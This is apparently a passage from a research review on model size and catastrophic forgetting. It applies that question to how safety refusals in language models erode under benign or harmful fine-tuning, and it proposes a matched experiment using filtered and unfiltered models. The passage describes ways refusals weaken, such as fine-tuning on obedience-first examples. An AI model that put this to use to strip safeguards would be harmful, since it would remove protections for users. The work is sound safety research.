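The best-known evidence that larger models forget less comes from image classifiers. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) taught pretrained networks to recognize five kinds of object and then five others. They tried many learning rates and stopping points for each network and recorded the best accuracy on the old task at each level of accuracy on the new one. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the old task, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

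Larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained, while networks trained from scratch forgot about the same amount at every size. Larger pretrained networks also represented different classes in directions closer to perpendicular, so learning one class would interfere less with another. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites other work that attributes the benefit of pretraining to flatter regions of the loss landscape, which would mean that curvature explains the size trend.

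Ramasesh and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments on language models, and later results on these models are mixed. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models can lose up to 80% of the progress they made in pretraining, while larger ones keep more. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study that found larger models forgot more, in the range from 1 to 7 billion parameters. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent trend with model size across abilities, although smaller models forgot more of some.

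Much of this disagreement may depend on what the researchers hold constant. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), forgetting in the Pythia family of open models fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million parameters to 0.1 at 12 billion. A nat is a unit of loss, and a rise of 3.1 nats cuts the probability the model gives the correct next token to about 1/22 of what it was, on average. But the paper attributes the trend to the amount of training per parameter. For the same number of tokens, the largest model gets 1/75 as much data per parameter as the smallest. With a longer training run, forgetting reappeared in the larger models too, so size had only delayed it.

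Cao and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same 1,600 benign examples, so Qwen3-32B received a quarter as much data per parameter as Qwen3-8B. That difference could partly explain why Qwen3-32B's refusals fell less.

Several findings that seem to conflict measure different things:

- Larger models have wider safety basins in random directions, but this doesn't protect them from harmful fine-tuning, which doesn't move the weights randomly.
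- Larger models rebounded faster when Ji and colleagues trained them on unsafe answers, but lost fewer refusals when Cao and colleagues trained them on benign data.
- Larger models score higher on StrongREJECT after harmful fine-tuning, but this scale rewards convincing answers, so part of the increase may be greater competence.
- Filtering becomes more effective with size by one measure but not by another. For Rathi and Radford's largest model, removing medical tokens was equivalent to cutting the compute spent on learning medicine by a factor of 7,000. Glarou and Jaggi measured the cost of relearning after document filtering, and it didn't rise with size.

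The results of Shenfeld and colleagues conflict with those of Ramasesh and colleagues in a way that is harder to explain. They compared old and new abilities in much the same way, but in language models, and found the same trade-off at every size. Larger models started out better, but like small ones, they had to give up prior abilities to reach high accuracy on science questions. Shenfeld and colleagues measured old abilities with general benchmarks, while Ramasesh and colleagues used a recently learned task, which may or may not account for the difference.

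The findings also conflict on the amount of pretraining. In the image classifiers, longer pretraining reduced forgetting, and training on the first task for ten times longer than necessary did no harm. In Ji and colleagues' language models, more pretraining and more alignment training both led to a faster fall. One possible reason is that the unsafe answers contradicted the safe ones, whereas the second image task was only different from the first. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) adds that the effect of a network's size depends on how much its internal features change during training, so there may be no single trend across training methods.

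None of the explanations predicts a trend with model size without extra assumptions. Model size is therefore a weak way to tell them apart until someone compares models at equal distances and with equal training per parameter.

### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would combine filtering, a matched control and matched distances. It needs two base models with the same architecture and training, one of them pretrained without a particular subject, such as hazardous biology. Researchers would then:

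1. Teach both models to refuse questions about that subject. In the same batches, teach them a neutral habit on an unrelated subject, such as restating every astronomy question before answering it. Both habits would get equal numbers of examples and equally formulaic openings.
2. Score each habit by its margin, the log-probability of the trained opening minus that of a direct answer. Training would continue until the average margin and its spread were the same for both habits in both models.
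3. Produce several weight changes for each model: random noise, a step straight toward the base model, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, and fine-tuning on a few examples that put obedience first. None of the data would mention biology or astronomy.
4. Rescale each change to the same series of lengths, for example 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the length of the weights. At each length, measure both margins, the accuracy of any biology answers, and the KL divergence from the base model.

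If the proximity account is right, only progress toward the base model should matter. The step straight toward the base model would do the most damage, and the two habits would fade together in both models.

The fragility account predicts that fine-tuning will do far more damage than adding noise of the same length to the weights, and that curvature measured beforehand will predict which habit disappears first. If safety is special, refusals should disappear before the restating habit. Removing biology from pretraining should not change this.

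If safety erosion is ordinary forgetting, a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions should lose its habit of refusing harmful requests at the same rate as its habit of restating questions, whether or not the data is filtered. Adding a few examples of one habit to the data should then protect that habit more than the other.

If the reactivation account is right, both models might stop refusing, but only the unfiltered one should give correct answers about biology. If a ready-made answer also competes with the refusal, as the account suggests, refusals should fade faster in the unfiltered model, while the restating habit should fade equally in both. Testing the strong form of the account requires one more run, in which each model trains on its own sampled answers. Training on these answers doesn't push the weights in any direction on average, so a steady drift toward the base model's outputs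 would be hard to explain without a pull toward pretraining.

If the filtered model lost its refusals more slowly, the result would still be ambiguous, because the model might have learned to refuse anything unfamiliar. Testing it on other subjects missing from its pretraining data would show whether it had. The experiment would also need several runs per condition. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, runs that differed only in their random seed typically varied by 5 points, and for 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, whether refusal counted as weakened depended on the seed.

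O'Brien and colleagues have already released the most expensive part of this experiment, their filtered and unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter models. However, they filtered whole documents, and Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model had trouble learning which questions to refuse. Researchers would have to confirm that both models still answer harmless requests before comparing how quickly their refusals disappear.
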